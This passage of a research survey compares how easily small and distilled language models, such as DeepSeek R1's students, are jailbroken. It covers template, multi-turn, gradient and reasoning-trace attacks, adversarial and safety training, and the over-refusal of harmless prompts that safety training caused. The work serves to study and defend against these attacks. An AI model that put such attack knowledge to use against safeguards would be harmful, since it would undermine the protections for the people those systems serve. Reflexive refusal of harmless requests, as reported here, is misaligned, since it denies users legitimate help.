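A capable model that understands 95% of attacks and refuses 80% of those has an attack success rate of 19%. A weak model that understands 20% and refuses 10% of those has a rate of 18%. The two look about equally robust, but the weak model rarely refuses attacks it understands. If its developer improves its comprehension without adding safety training, its attack success rate will rise toward 90%.

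Comparing plain requests with elaborate attacks helps separate these cases. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Model | Plain request | Evolved template | Conversation | Average of 12 methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobiLlama 0.5B | 52.9 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 31.6 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B (v0.2) | 47.1 | 1.4 | 22.9 | 25.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 27.1 | 25.7 | 18.6 | 28.9 |
| Phi-4-mini | 14.3 | 4.3 | 54.3 | 27.5 |
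| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 14.3 | 72.9 | 47.1 | 43.2 |

MobiLlama answers over half of the plain harmful requests, but the template and conversation attacks almost never work on it. Judged by the average alone, it would seem safer than Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, even though Qwen refuses far more of the plain requests.

Wang and colleagues checked this explanation by having another model rate how relevant each answer was to the harmful request. The families that best resisted elaborate attacks gave the least relevant answers, and the relevance of their answers dropped the most from plain requests to attacks. The researchers also tested a defense that splits the words of a prompt in unusual places. In one case it worked for the same reason, because MobiLlama 1B read "identity theft" as "identify the ft" and wrote something harmless.

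Weak models are also less useful to an attacker when they comply. Answers from most of the vulnerable families were highly repetitive, while the two larger models rarely repeated themselves. The success rate counts a vague, circular answer the same as a detailed one if the classifier judges both harmful.

Phi-4-mini has the third-lowest average attack success rate of the 59 models. The multi-turn conversation succeeds against it 54.3% of the time, one of the highest rates in the study, so the model can evidently follow a long attack. Its low rates on the other attacks therefore probably reflect real refusals rather than an inability to follow the attacks. Microsoft trained it, like the other Phi models, on carefully selected and synthetic text, and Wang and colleagues suggest that such curation may help with safety. They mainly compare the older Phi-3-mini models, which were trained on 3.3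 trillion tokens and averaged 33.0% and 36.6%, with Llama-3.2-3B, which was trained on 9 trillion and averaged 39.3%. They call the link between curation and safety only a hypothesis because the models also differ in architecture and safety training.

The two Phi-3-mini models differ mainly in context length, which is 4,000 tokens for one and 128,000 for the other. Three attacks that use long prompts or conversations succeeded 11 to 16 percentage points more often against the 128,000-token version. Here, too, the model that could process more of an attack was more vulnerable to it.

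### DeepSeek's students under attack

The R1 students matched or beat much larger models on mathematics, but they had little training in refusal. The 1.5-billion-parameter student gave harmful answers to 27% of the plain requests and the 7-billion-parameter student to 51%. Nearly all their reasoning traces began with a plan for carrying out the request and no indication that anything was wrong with it. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of safety examples in the distillation data.

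The smaller student nevertheless looks fairly robust, with an average attack success rate of 28.9%, against 40.3% for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Alibaba's own chat model of the same size. More than half of that difference comes from two template attacks. One succeeded on 25.7% of requests to the student and 74.3% of requests to the Instruct model, and the other on 47.1% and 77.1%, respectively. The student may have been worse at following the templates.

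The test also cut off every answer at 512 tokens. The models distilled from R1 often write thousands of tokens before they reach an answer, so the limit could have hidden harmful help that came later. Other tests of plain requests make this more likely. In *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025), the smallest distilled model gave harmful answers to 81.8% of the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, compared with 7.7% for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. On a separate set of jailbreak prompts, the rates were much closer, at 46.8% and 39.6%.

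The students also rank differently in the *STAR-1* results, where the 7-billion-parameter student answered 63.9% of the StrongREJECT requests, fewer than the 1.5-billion-parameter one. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (Shen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports almost the same figures on the same test, 67.1% for the larger student and 84.0% for the smaller. The smallest student's lower rate in the 59-model study is therefore probably due to that study's limit or classifier.

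Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RealSafe-R1*, tested five of the students on StrongREJECT with and without attacks. They scored each answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance, so their results aren't directly comparable with success rates.

| Student | Plain request | Repeated rewriting | Persuasive rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
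| Llama 8B | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.61 |

All five students were trained on the same teacher data. The larger ones are much safer on plain requests, but repeatedly rewriting the requests reverses that advantage. The smallest student is the most harmful of the five on plain requests, yet its score of 0.48 under attack is the lowest in the column. It is less harmful under attack than without one, as one would expect of a model that loses track of the request.

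### Adding the missing data

Wang and colleagues checked whether a lack of safety examples caused the weakness by testing two more versions of the 1.5-billion-parameter student, which other researchers had trained on such examples. The attacks' average success rate was 28.9% against the original student, 6.7% against the STAR-1 version and 1.6% against the RealSafe-R1 version. The rates for these two versions are far below the lowest average among the 59 models (20.1%) and the averages for the two larger ones (40.6% and 51.4%).

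R1 itself wrote the examples for both versions. For *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues collected about 41,000 harmful requests, gave R1 a written safety policy for each category, and had it reason about the policy before answering. GPT-4o then scored the results, and the researchers kept the best 1,000. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues told R1 to look for risks and refuse clearly when it found them, and collected 15,000 examples. The safer students had the same teacher and the same number of parameters as the originals, but the researchers gave the teacher different instructions about what to write.

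The 1.6% average is limited evidence. A third of the RealSafe-R1 examples were jailbreak prompts, so that student had been trained on similar attacks. The figure also averages 12 methods, so one of them could have a success rate of up to about 19% if the others never worked. The multi-turn conversation's success rate against the original student was 18.6%, so the average can't show whether the added data helped against that method. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues trained three other small models against one template attack. The average success rate against them fell from 58% to 10%, but the rate for the multi-turn conversation hardly changed.

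The content of the safety examples matters more than their number. Shen and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter student on answers to the same 1,000 jailbreak prompts in several forms. The student's average success rate over four tests was 66.7% before training:

- **Refusals alone:** 62.6%.
- **Refusals with a full explanation** of what the prompt is after, how it hides this and how to respond: 6.7%.
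- **Refusals with one of those three parts missing:** between 30% and 34%.

The student, the prompts and the amount of data were the same each time, so the differences come from the text of the answers. However, a different set of 1,000 direct refusals in the same study brought the rate down to 27.4%, so refusals alone are not always so weak.

In the *STAR-1* experiments, adding explanatory traces to the refusals in the training data helped the smallest student most. Its safety rate, the share of answers a classifier judged safe, was 90.3% with the traces and 54.1% without them. For the 8-billion-parameter student, the rates were 94.6% and 89.5%.

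Published gains may not carry over to another laboratory. Wang, Tu and colleagues reported that the 7-billion-parameter student answered 1.0% of StrongREJECT requests harmfully after training on the *STAR-1* data, but when Shen and colleagues trained it on the same data, the rate was 47.6%. Differences in training settings may explain this, and Shen and colleagues were also comparing the data with their own method. Their method worked less well on the smallest student, which still had an average attack success rate of 27.8%. Size doesn't explain all the variation, because the 14-billion-parameter student ended at 20.6%, well above the 7-billion-parameter student.

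### Refusing harmless requests

A model can reach a very low attack success rate by refusing everything. XSTest checks for this with 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous and 200 harmful ones. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each student fully refused before and after training on the RealSafe-R1 data.

| Student | Harmless prompts | Harmful prompts | Difference between the two (points) |
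|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 18.0 → 72.0 | 35.5 → 85.5 | 17.5 → 13.5 |
| Qwen 7B | 8.4 → 88.8 | 35.5 → 98.0 | 27.1 → 9.2 |
| Llama 8B | 6.8 → 35.6 | 24.5 → 87.0 | 17.7 → 51.4 |
| Qwen 14B | 4.8 → 23.6 | 24.5 → 87.0 | 19.7 → 63.4 |
| Qwen 32B | 4.8 → 18.8 | 26.5 → 81.0 | 21.7 → 62.2 |

The training made the smallest student no better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. It refuses most of both, and will probably refuse any question with an alarming word in it, such as how to carry out a risky plan. Much of its resistance to jailbreaks must come from this general reluctance. The 100% limit on refusal rates doesn't explain the lack of improvement, because the odds show it too. The odds of refusing a harmful prompt were 2.5 times the odds of refusing a harmless one before the training and 2.3 times afterwards. For the 32-billion-parameter student, this ratio rose from about 7 to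 18.

The jump between 7 and 8 billion parameters is too abrupt for size to explain. DeepSeek made the two smallest students from Qwen models specialized in mathematics and the other three from general-purpose models. Starting from a broader model may have helped those three learn what counts as harmful. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues also point out that their data contained no harmless prompts, which would have shown the students when to help.

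The *STAR-1* students also refused too many harmless requests, so Wang, Tu and colleagues tried adding harmless examples to the training data. They had GPT-4o turn harmful requests into harmless ones with similar wording, such as a question about breaking into a locked spreadsheet instead of a house, and R1 answered them. With 915 of these examples, two R1 students' score for helping with harmless prompts rose from 68.9% to 78.1%, on a scale that counts a partial refusal as half, but their safety rate fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

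Neither set of safety examples reduced the smallest student's accuracy much. After the RealSafe-R1 training, MATH-500 stayed at 86% and AIME 2024 fell from 31.0% to 25.3%. After STAR-1, MATH-500 fell from 78.2% to 76.2% and AIME fell from 30.0% to 23.3%, a difference of two questions. The average of five reasoning tests fell from 44.2% to 43.0%. The 7-billion-parameter student lost more, 3.0 points on average and 5.5 on a programming test.

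### Refusals lost and refusals never learned

Five of R1's six students had little ability to refuse before distillation, because DeepSeek started them from base models, which had not been through a developer's safety training. Only the 70-billion-parameter student started from an Instruct model. The other five differ from Instruct models of the same size in both their R1 data and their lack of safety training, so comparing the two groups can wrongly suggest that distillation removed the ability to refuse.

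A controlled experiment avoids this problem by starting with students that already refuse harmful requests. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled larger models into Instruct models of 2 and 3 billion parameters from the same families, using about 15,000 harmless instructions and leaving the students' size unchanged. The loss gave equal weight to the teacher's probabilities and the reference answers. After distillation, the attack success rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, rose from 12.2% to 39.8% for Llama, from 11.6% to 19.6% for Gemma and from 17.7% to 30.8% for Qwen.

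Ordinary fine-tuning on the reference answers, without a teacher, also raised these rates, to 22.5%, 13.3% and 31.9%. Distillation damaged Llama and Gemma more than fine-tuning did, and Qwen slightly less. Much of the loss of robustness therefore comes from training on data without refusals, whether or not a teacher produced it.

Budathoki and colleagues also found that formatting affects jailbreak success rates. When they left out the markers that separate a user's turn from the model's, Qwen's rate stayed at 17.8% and Gemma's rose only to 14.3%, though Llama's still reached 29.8%. Without the markers, the quality of the students' ordinary answers also improved less. They conclude that the student's format, not the teacher's, is the main cause. But in their results, using the markers for the student alone raised success rates by only 1 to 2 points, and the large increases mostly appeared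 when both models had them.

*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compared all six of R1's students with Instruct models from the same families. One task was to identify risky content in multiple-choice questions, and another was to respond to risky questions. The table gives the Instruct model's result and then the student's, in percent.

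| Student | Risky content identified | Discrimination identified | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 51.5 → 54.4 | 50.7 → 38.3 | 15.8 → 7.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 70.0 → 66.5 | 61.5 → 36.1 | 7.1 → 3.0 |
| Llama 8B | 69.2 → 76.5 | 66.7 → 64.8 | 3.7 → 3.0 |
| Qwen 14B | 91.6 → 81.9 | 83.5 → 64.8 | 0.0 → 1.3 |
| Qwen 32B | 87.7 → 82.1 | 73.5 → 57.0 | 0.0 → 0.9 |
| Llama 70B | 87.4 → 82.6 | 76.5 → 62.2 | 6.9 → 3.5 |

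Four of the six students were worse at identifying risky content, and all six were worse at identifying discrimination. Zhang, Lei and colleagues conclude that distillation harms safety. But the rate in the last column, the closest measure to an attack success rate, fell for four students and rose from zero to about 1% for the other two. Llama 8B probably benefited from the Chinese text in DeepSeek's data, since Llama models are pretrained on little Chinese. The tests contain no jailbreaks, so they measure how the students respond to ordinary questions on risky subjects.

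Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, tested jailbreaks on 32 open models with between 3 and 235 billion parameters. They too found no consistent relation between size and safety. Distillation from R1 had mixed effects under attacks that add text to the prompt. It made Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-32B safer, made little difference to Qwen 7B and 14B, and made Llama 70B much less safe, with the attack success rate on one set of requests rising from 7.9% to 58.6%. Llama 70B was the only original student that started from a safety-trained model, so it had the most safety training to lose. The comparison is slightly inexact because Li, Zhen and colleagues name Llama 3.1 as the starting point, while DeepSeek used the later Llama 3.3.

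The scoring also makes reasoning models look worse. A response counts as harmful if either the trace or the final answer is harmful, while a model that answers directly is scored only on its answer. On one test of Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode, 13.3% of final answers were harmful, but 21.9% of responses counted as harmful. This rule could explain some of the apparent loss after distillation, but hardly a rise of 50 points.

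### Does a safer teacher help?

Developers might try to avoid these losses by choosing a safer teacher. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* that distilling from a more trustworthy teacher makes a small model more reliable. They distilled Qwen2.5-7B into Qwen2.5-3B on general instructions and measured ethics, privacy, fairness and robustness to noisy or unfamiliar inputs. The student's overall score rose from 54.9% to 56.5%, with gains in all four areas.

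Lin and colleagues tried only one teacher, so their experiment doesn't really test the choice of teacher. That teacher scored 55.2% overall, barely above the untrained student, and its robustness score of 67.1% was below the student's 68.8%. The student's robustness still rose to 69.9%, so it can't simply have copied its robustness from the teacher. Practice on the instructions might have produced the same gain. Lin and colleagues expect larger and more trustworthy teachers to help more, but they didn't try any. Their robustness tests include no jailbreaks.

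In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), researchers trained students on a teacher's safe responses to protect them against jailbreaks in many languages, but the students became easier to jailbreak. The paper attributes this partly to borderline examples, partly to weaknesses passed on by the teacher, and partly to the students losing what they had learned earlier. Removing the borderline examples reduced the harm and lowered the jailbreak rate for two models, but some loss in reasoning remained.

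## Model size and attack strength in controlled experiments

The models in jailbreak surveys differ in training as well as size, which may be why the survey of 59 small models found almost no relation between parameter count and average attack success. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) varied size while keeping the training the same. It mainly used the ten Pythia models, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, which share one design and were trained on the same 300 billion tokens of text. It also tested Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 14 billion parameters), whose training is less uniform and less public.

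They turned each model into a classifier by replacing its output layer with one that chooses between two labels. This leaves the smallest Pythia with 7.6 million parameters and the largest with 11.6 billion. They then fine-tuned every model on 20,000 examples of each task. The table shows the lowest accuracy from several runs on ordinary inputs, in percent.

| Task | What the model decides | Smallest Pythia | Largest Pythia |
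|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | whether an email is spam | 98.0 | 99.0 |
| IMDB | whether a film review is positive | 86.1 | 95.5 |
| Helpful | which of two conversations has the more helpful assistant | 60.9 | 60.9 |
| Harmless | which of two conversations has the more harmless assistant | 59.4 | 68.8 |
| PasswordMatch | whether two strings are the same | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| WordLength | which of two words is longer | 87.6 | 96.0 |

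All three attacks add a short string of tokens to the input without changing its correct label. One tries random strings. GCG uses the model's gradients to choose which token to replace next. BEAST builds a string one token at a time, keeping the most promising candidates. An attack succeeds if the model classified the input correctly before the attack and incorrectly afterwards. This excludes inputs the model already got wrong, so low accuracy alone doesn't make a model look less robust.

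### What size alone buys

Larger Pythia models were more robust on average, but the benefit depended heavily on the task. On IMDB, the gradient attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On WordLength, size gave no protection. On Spam, the attack succeeded more often against the 6.7-billion-parameter model than against the 124-million-parameter model.

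In *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, a talk by one of the researchers, Gleave (2024) reports that the attack's success rate on Spam fell from about 90% against the smallest model to about 10% against the largest. The two models' accuracy on ordinary email is within a percentage point, despite this large difference in robustness. A ceiling on accuracy can't explain much of the contrast, because the largest model's odds of classifying an ordinary email correctly are only about twice the smallest model's, while the attack's odds of success are about 81 times as high against the smallest model as against the largest.

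Size is the only planned difference between these models, so it can evidently produce a robustness gap that an ordinary test doesn't detect. However, the largest model has about 1,500 times as many parameters as the smallest. If the effect is spread evenly over that range, each tenfold increase in size cuts the attack's odds of success by a factor of about four. Gleave calls the effect weak and noisy.

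In *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, an early account of the experiments, Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models from several checkpoints saved during the last 3% of pretraining. Chance differences between checkpoints or random seeds sometimes affected robustness more than doubling the model's size did, and occasionally more than increasing it tenfold. Howe and colleagues suggest that training can reach many solutions that do equally well on ordinary inputs, but that only some of them hold up under attack.

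Larger Qwen2.5 models resisted attacks better than smaller ones on Harmless but not on Spam. Howe and colleagues suspect that distillation is part of the reason, because larger models generated much of Qwen2.5's pretraining text. This may have made the small models as robust as the large ones on Spam, the easier task, but not on Harmless. That would be a rare case of distillation protecting a model. But distillation isn't needed to explain the Spam result, because size didn't help Pythia on Spam either, between 124 million and 6.7 billion parameters, and Pythia's training text dates from 2020, before developers made much use of synthetic text.

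### How success grows with attack compute

Spending more compute on an attack has a much more regular effect than changing the model's size. Write $\rho$ for the attack success rate and $\kappa$ for the compute the attacker spends. For each model, Howe and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the odds of success:

$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}=a\log_{10}\kappa+b \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}=10^b\kappa^a$$

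The slope $a$ measures how quickly the odds of success rise with compute. Raising the success rate from 10% to 50% multiplies the odds by nine, which takes nine times the compute if $a$ is 1 and three times if $a$ is 2. When success is rare, $\rho$ itself grows in proportion to $\kappa^a$.

With the gradient attack, the slope was usually lower for larger Pythia models on Spam, IMDB, Helpful and Harmless, so an attacker gained less from the same proportional increase in compute. Size made little difference to the slope on PasswordMatch and WordLength. With BEAST on Spam, the slope rose with size, so an attacker gained more from the same increase against larger models.

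How much more compute does an attacker need to reach the same success rate on a model ten times larger? The attack proceeds in iterations, each of which runs the model a fixed number of times, and the cost of a run is proportional to the number of parameters $N$. If success takes $t$ iterations, then

$$\frac{\kappa_{\text{large}}}{\kappa_{\text{small}}}=\frac{N_{\text{large}}}{N_{\text{small}}}\times\frac{t_{\text{large}}}{t_{\text{small}}}$$

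Pretraining a Pythia model takes about $1.8\times10^{12}$ operations per parameter, or $1.8\times10^{21}$ for a model with 1 billion parameters. On Spam, an attack succeeded about half the time using a millionth of the pretraining compute, or $1.8\times10^{15}$ operations for this model. Running the same number of iterations on a 10-billion-parameter model takes ten times as many operations, $1.8\times10^{16}$.

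For Qwen2.5, attack compute rose roughly in proportion to model size, because models of different sizes needed similar numbers of iterations. Larger Pythia models needed more iterations. If a tenfold increase in size cuts the odds of a successful attack by a factor of four, the attacker needs four times as many iterations to compensate when the slope $a$ is 1, and twice as many when $a$ is 2. Total compute then rises 40-fold or 20-fold, respectively. These two slopes are illustrative, since actual slopes vary with the task and the model.

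If a model is ten times larger, a tenfold increase in the compute needed to attack it is a poor measure of robustness, because the model also costs its owner ten times as much to run. Howe and colleagues therefore express attack compute as a fraction of pretraining compute in their main comparisons. By that measure, larger models were usually harder to attack, but not on every task.

### Adversarial training at different sizes

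Adversarial training means attacking a model, adding the attacked inputs to its training data with their correct labels, and repeating the process. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 examples and trained the model on a mixture of 1,000 ordinary and attacked examples. They trained the smallest Pythia models for up to 60 rounds and the largest for five, so that each used a similar amount of compute.

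Five rounds of adversarial training cut the gradient attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks, while accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed the same or rose. On Spam, an attack using a millionth of the pretraining compute had succeeded half the time. After a small amount of adversarial training, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time.

Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but more compute overall, because each round used more. They kept any initial advantage but did not extend it. A developer would therefore do better with a large model when attacked examples are scarce and a small one when compute is limited.

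A deployed model will face attacks that its developer didn't train it against. The table shows how well protection carried over to other attacks.

| Attack in training | Attack in testing | Result by model size |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search, up to 64 iterations | the same search, 128 iterations | protection carried over at every size |
| Gradient search | BEAST, which is weaker | protection carried over at every size |
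| Random strings | gradient search | small Pythia models gained more, with success rates falling from above 95% to below 75% |
| String at the end | string inserted 90% of the way through | large Pythia models kept most of their protection, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving |
| String at the end | string at the start | no Pythia model was reliably protected |

Moving the string from the end of the prompt to nearly the end hardly changes the attack, but it made much of the small models' training ineffective. They may have learned a defense specific to the last few tokens, while the large models learned something more general. On Spam, though, even the smallest Qwen2.5 model remained robust after the move. The last row comes from a single run because attacks at the start of a prompt take much more compute to test.

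The result for random strings reverses one from the July 2024 account, in which Howe and colleagues reported that training on random strings protected only the larger models against gradient search. They had tested models of up to about 1 billion parameters against a weaker version of the search. Conclusions about which model sizes generalize better can evidently change with the strength of the attack.

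### Offense against defense

To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues measured how much compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate as the defender spends more on adversarial training. If the attacker's requirement is $A$ and the defender's spending is $D$, the trend on their logarithmic plots is roughly

$$A\propto D^{\,s}$$

The exponent $s$ was below 1 for every model size. With an $s$ of 0.5, for example, doubling the defender's compute raises the compute the attacker needs by only 41%. If both sides double their compute, the attack success rate rises. The exponent was even lower when the attacker put the string somewhere the defender hadn't trained for.

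Larger models shift the balance toward the defender, because attacking them takes more compute for the same amount of defense compute. Howe and colleagues argue that if the trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large, adversarially trained model will eventually take more compute than defending it. They are extrapolating from classifiers with at most 11.6 billion parameters. Gleave is less hopeful about the present balance, saying that defense takes orders of magnitude more compute than attack and that larger models are also more valuable to exploit.

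The comparison is somewhat unfair to the defender, who spends compute on adversarial training once, while the attacker spends it on every input. But the attacker may need only one success, and the defender has to guess which attacks to train against.

### When the attacker is another language model

An attacker's strength depends on more than compute. People try to jailbreak chat models by rewording the request, inventing a role or approaching the subject gradually, and a language model can do the same. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models, covering 29 targets. They first fine-tuned the attackers not to refuse the task. Each attack could make up to 25 attempts and counted as a success if any of them produced a harmful answer.

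They measured capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. If $m_a$ is the attacker's score and $m_t$ the target's, the capability gap is the difference between the logarithms of their odds:

$$\delta=\ln\frac{m_a}{1-m_a}-\ln\frac{m_t}{1-m_t},\qquad \ln\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}=k\delta+b$$

The median fit over most of the targets has $k=1.73$ and $b=-0.79$. With these values, an attacker that scores 62%, about the highest in the study, has a predicted success rate of 68% against a target that scores 40%, 31% against a target with the same score, and 9% against a target that scores 80%. The curve for the Qwen2.5 family closely matched the results for closed reasoning models that were not used in the fit.

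By this formula, a small model and a large one with the same MMLU-Pro score are equally hard to jailbreak. But the formula assumes that the two models had similar safety training, which can make a large difference. All three sizes of Llama 2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 resisted attacks far better than their scores predict, probably because Meta trained them to refuse very readily or trained them on attacks. Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT conversations, is much easier to jailbreak than Llama 2, but it follows the general trend. The models distilled from DeepSeek's R1 were not tested as targets. They may be easier to jailbreak than their scores predict, since distillation raised those scores without adding much refusal training.

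Panfilov and colleagues varied the attacker carefully, but their targets are released models, so a high MMLU-Pro score may partly reflect newer and more thorough safety training. Their trend also conflicts with one result from the survey of 59 models, where a multi-turn conversation produced harmful answers more often from more capable models. Many of the 59 models were too weak to follow the conversation. Panfilov and colleagues took the best result across several attacks and attackers, which gives a weak target many more chances to produce a harmful answer.

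### Tests that seem to favor smaller models

In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) altered words in 285 MMLU questions until a chosen target model got them wrong, and gave these altered questions to smaller models in the same family. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after the attack for three Llama 3.2 models.

| Target of the attack | 1B | 3B | 11B |
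|---|---|---|---|
| 11B | 45 → 42 | 59 → 51 | 69 → 52 |
| 3B | 45 → 40 | 59 → 42 | – |

They conclude that larger models may be disproportionately sensitive to some changes. But the program had searched for words that would mislead the larger model, so the attack was not designed for the smaller ones. When the 3-billion-parameter model was the target, it lost 17 points, the same number the 11-billion-parameter model lost when it was the target. The smaller model's loss was a larger share of its original score, at 29% against 25%. Comparing the models under attacks designed for each therefore gives no sign that the larger one is more fragile.

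For Qwen2, the 7-billion-parameter target lost 5 points and the smaller model lost 7, which goes against the claim. These figures are doubtful, however, because the larger model's scores are identical to those reported for an attack aimed at a Llama model, and Qwen2-7B lost 22 points to the same method in another experiment that targeted it directly.

The evidence from reasoning models is stronger. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested the five R1 students with 7 to 70 billion parameters and two other families of reasoning models. It put unhelpful text at the start of a model's reasoning trace and let the model continue. In one condition, the inserted text was the first tenth of a trace about an unrelated question.

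With irrelevant reasoning inserted, the smallest R1 student solved 1.3 times as many problems as the largest, although the largest did better without the insertion. Small models also recovered best in the other two families. The larger students were better at recognizing irrelevant text when asked about it directly, but this did not help them abandon it. In 28 of 30 failures that Yang and colleagues read, the 70-billion-parameter student continued the irrelevant reasoning, often pausing to check the steps of the wrong problem.

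In a similar attack, the user asked a harmless question, and the researchers inserted a harmful one and a short jailbreak into the trace. The smallest model in each family was again the most robust. It also returned to the user's question most often, so its low rate of harmful answers isn't due only to an inability to write them. When the same kind of jailbreak was in the user's message instead, the larger R1 students resisted it better than the smaller ones.

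Whether size helps or hurts therefore seems to depend on where the attack enters. Larger models may be more inclined to continue reasoning that looks like their own, though Yang and colleagues did not test this. An outsider can rarely write into a model's reasoning trace directly, but a web page or program output that the model reads while reasoning could have a similar effect. The five R1 students also started from different base models, so differences between them are not due to size alone.

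### From classifiers to chat models and distilled students

In their one test of chat models, Howe and colleagues ran the gradient attack on Qwen2.5 Instruct models using harmful requests from StrongREJECT. Robustness increased with each step up in size. The researchers attribute this to safety training, since the pattern resembles the one for classifiers after adversarial training. The attack success rate counts only requests that a model refused before the attack, which were about 56% of the total for the smallest model and 98% for the largest. The smallest model was therefore probably tested on the requests it refused most reliably, so the figures may understate its disadvantage.

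That result covers only one model family and one attack. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, found a similar but statistically insignificant trend in seven chat models. An attack on a classifier succeeds as soon as one label changes, whereas a jailbreak also has to get a usable answer from the chat model. The gradient attack also needs access to the model's parameters, which an attacker has for an open-weights student but usually not for a closed teacher.

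Howe and colleagues did not train distilled and undistilled models of the same size, so their results are evidence only about how a student's size affects its robustness. DeepSeek-R1 has about 21 times as many parameters as its 32-billion-parameter student, and Inkling has 3.5 times as many as Inkling-Small. In the Pythia experiments, size differences of this order had modest effects, and chance in training could sometimes matter more. If the same holds for much larger chat models, then when a student is far easier to jailbreak than a teacher a few times its size, most of the difference probably comes from the student's training.

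Adversarial training reduced attack success at every model size, much as safety examples did for the smallest model distilled from R1. But small Pythia models often lost this protection when the attack string appeared in a different position, so a developer would need to train a small distilled model on a wider variety of attacks than a large model requires.

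## Stated confidence after on-policy distillation

To match a larger model's robustness, a small model must also be at least as well calibrated. On-policy distillation trains the student on every token it writes, including those that state its confidence, so this training can change the student's calibration as well as its accuracy.

### Measures of calibration

Suppose a model answers $N$ questions. Let $c_i$ be its stated confidence in answer $i$, from 0 to 1, and let $r_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The overconfidence gap is average confidence minus accuracy, and the Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and result:

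$$\text{gap}=\frac1N\sum_i(c_i-r_i),\qquad \text{Brier}=\frac1N\sum_i(c_i-r_i)^2$$

If a model gives ten answers at 95% confidence and six are right, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy is 0.35. Its Brier score, where lower is better, is the average of $0.05^2$ for each right answer and $0.95^2$ for each wrong one, or about 0.36. If the model had stated 60% confidence for the same ten answers, the gap would be zero and the Brier score would be 0.24.

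The gap can miss errors that cancel out. Suppose a model gives five answers at 90% confidence and five at 30%, and three of each five are right. Average confidence and accuracy are both 60%, so the gap is zero, even though every stated figure is 30 points off. Expected calibration error (ECE) catches this by sorting the answers into bins $B_m$ of similar confidence and averaging the size of the mismatch in each bin:

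$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_m)-\text{confidence}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here it is 0.30. In the first example, where all ten answers fall in one bin, it equals the gap of 0.35.

A model that always states its average accuracy has a perfect ECE, but its stated confidence does not show which answers are wrong. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports a ranking score, the probability that a right answer has strictly higher stated confidence than a wrong one. Ties count as zero, so a model that states 95% every time scores 0. AUROC, the more common measure, counts a tie as half and would give that model 0.5, the same as random guessing.

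### A teacher that has seen the answer

Zhang and colleagues at Salesforce studied two methods in which the same model is both teacher and student. The student is given only the question. In self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), the teacher is also given an expert's worked answer. In self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), the teacher is instead given a successful attempt by the student, along with the question and any feedback from the program that marks the attempts. In both methods, the student writes an answer ending in a line such as "Confidence: 0.85", and the teacher scores every token with the reverse KL loss.

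Giving the teacher a correct solution improves the teacher's guidance on the reasoning but distorts its guidance on the confidence line. With the solution in its prompt, the teacher gives most of its probability to figures near 1.0, and the student learns to state similar figures for questions it must answer without the solution.

Let $\mu(x)$ be the student's chance of answering question $x$ correctly by itself, and $\mu_T(x,z)$ the chance when the model also has the extra information $z$. Zhang and colleagues prove three propositions. If $z$ says anything about correctness that the question doesn't, no rule based on the question alone can reproduce $\mu_T$. If $z$ says anything about the reasoning, the teacher's answers vary less than the student's, and imitation pushes the student toward the same narrow set of answers. And because developers choose $z$ to be helpful, the teacher's chance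 of success is too high a target on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mu_T(x,z)-\mu(x)\right]>0$$

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, gave DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter R1 student 100 mathematics problems that it often failed. It solved 30% of them unaided and 98% with the full solution in its prompt. A student that learned to state 98% confidence on these problems would be 68 percentage points too confident without the solution. Adding the solution also reduced the model's use of words such as "wait", "maybe" and "perhaps" from 182.5 per answer to 8.8. Much of that drop reflects shorter answers, but the rate per thousand tokens also fell, from about 14 to 5.

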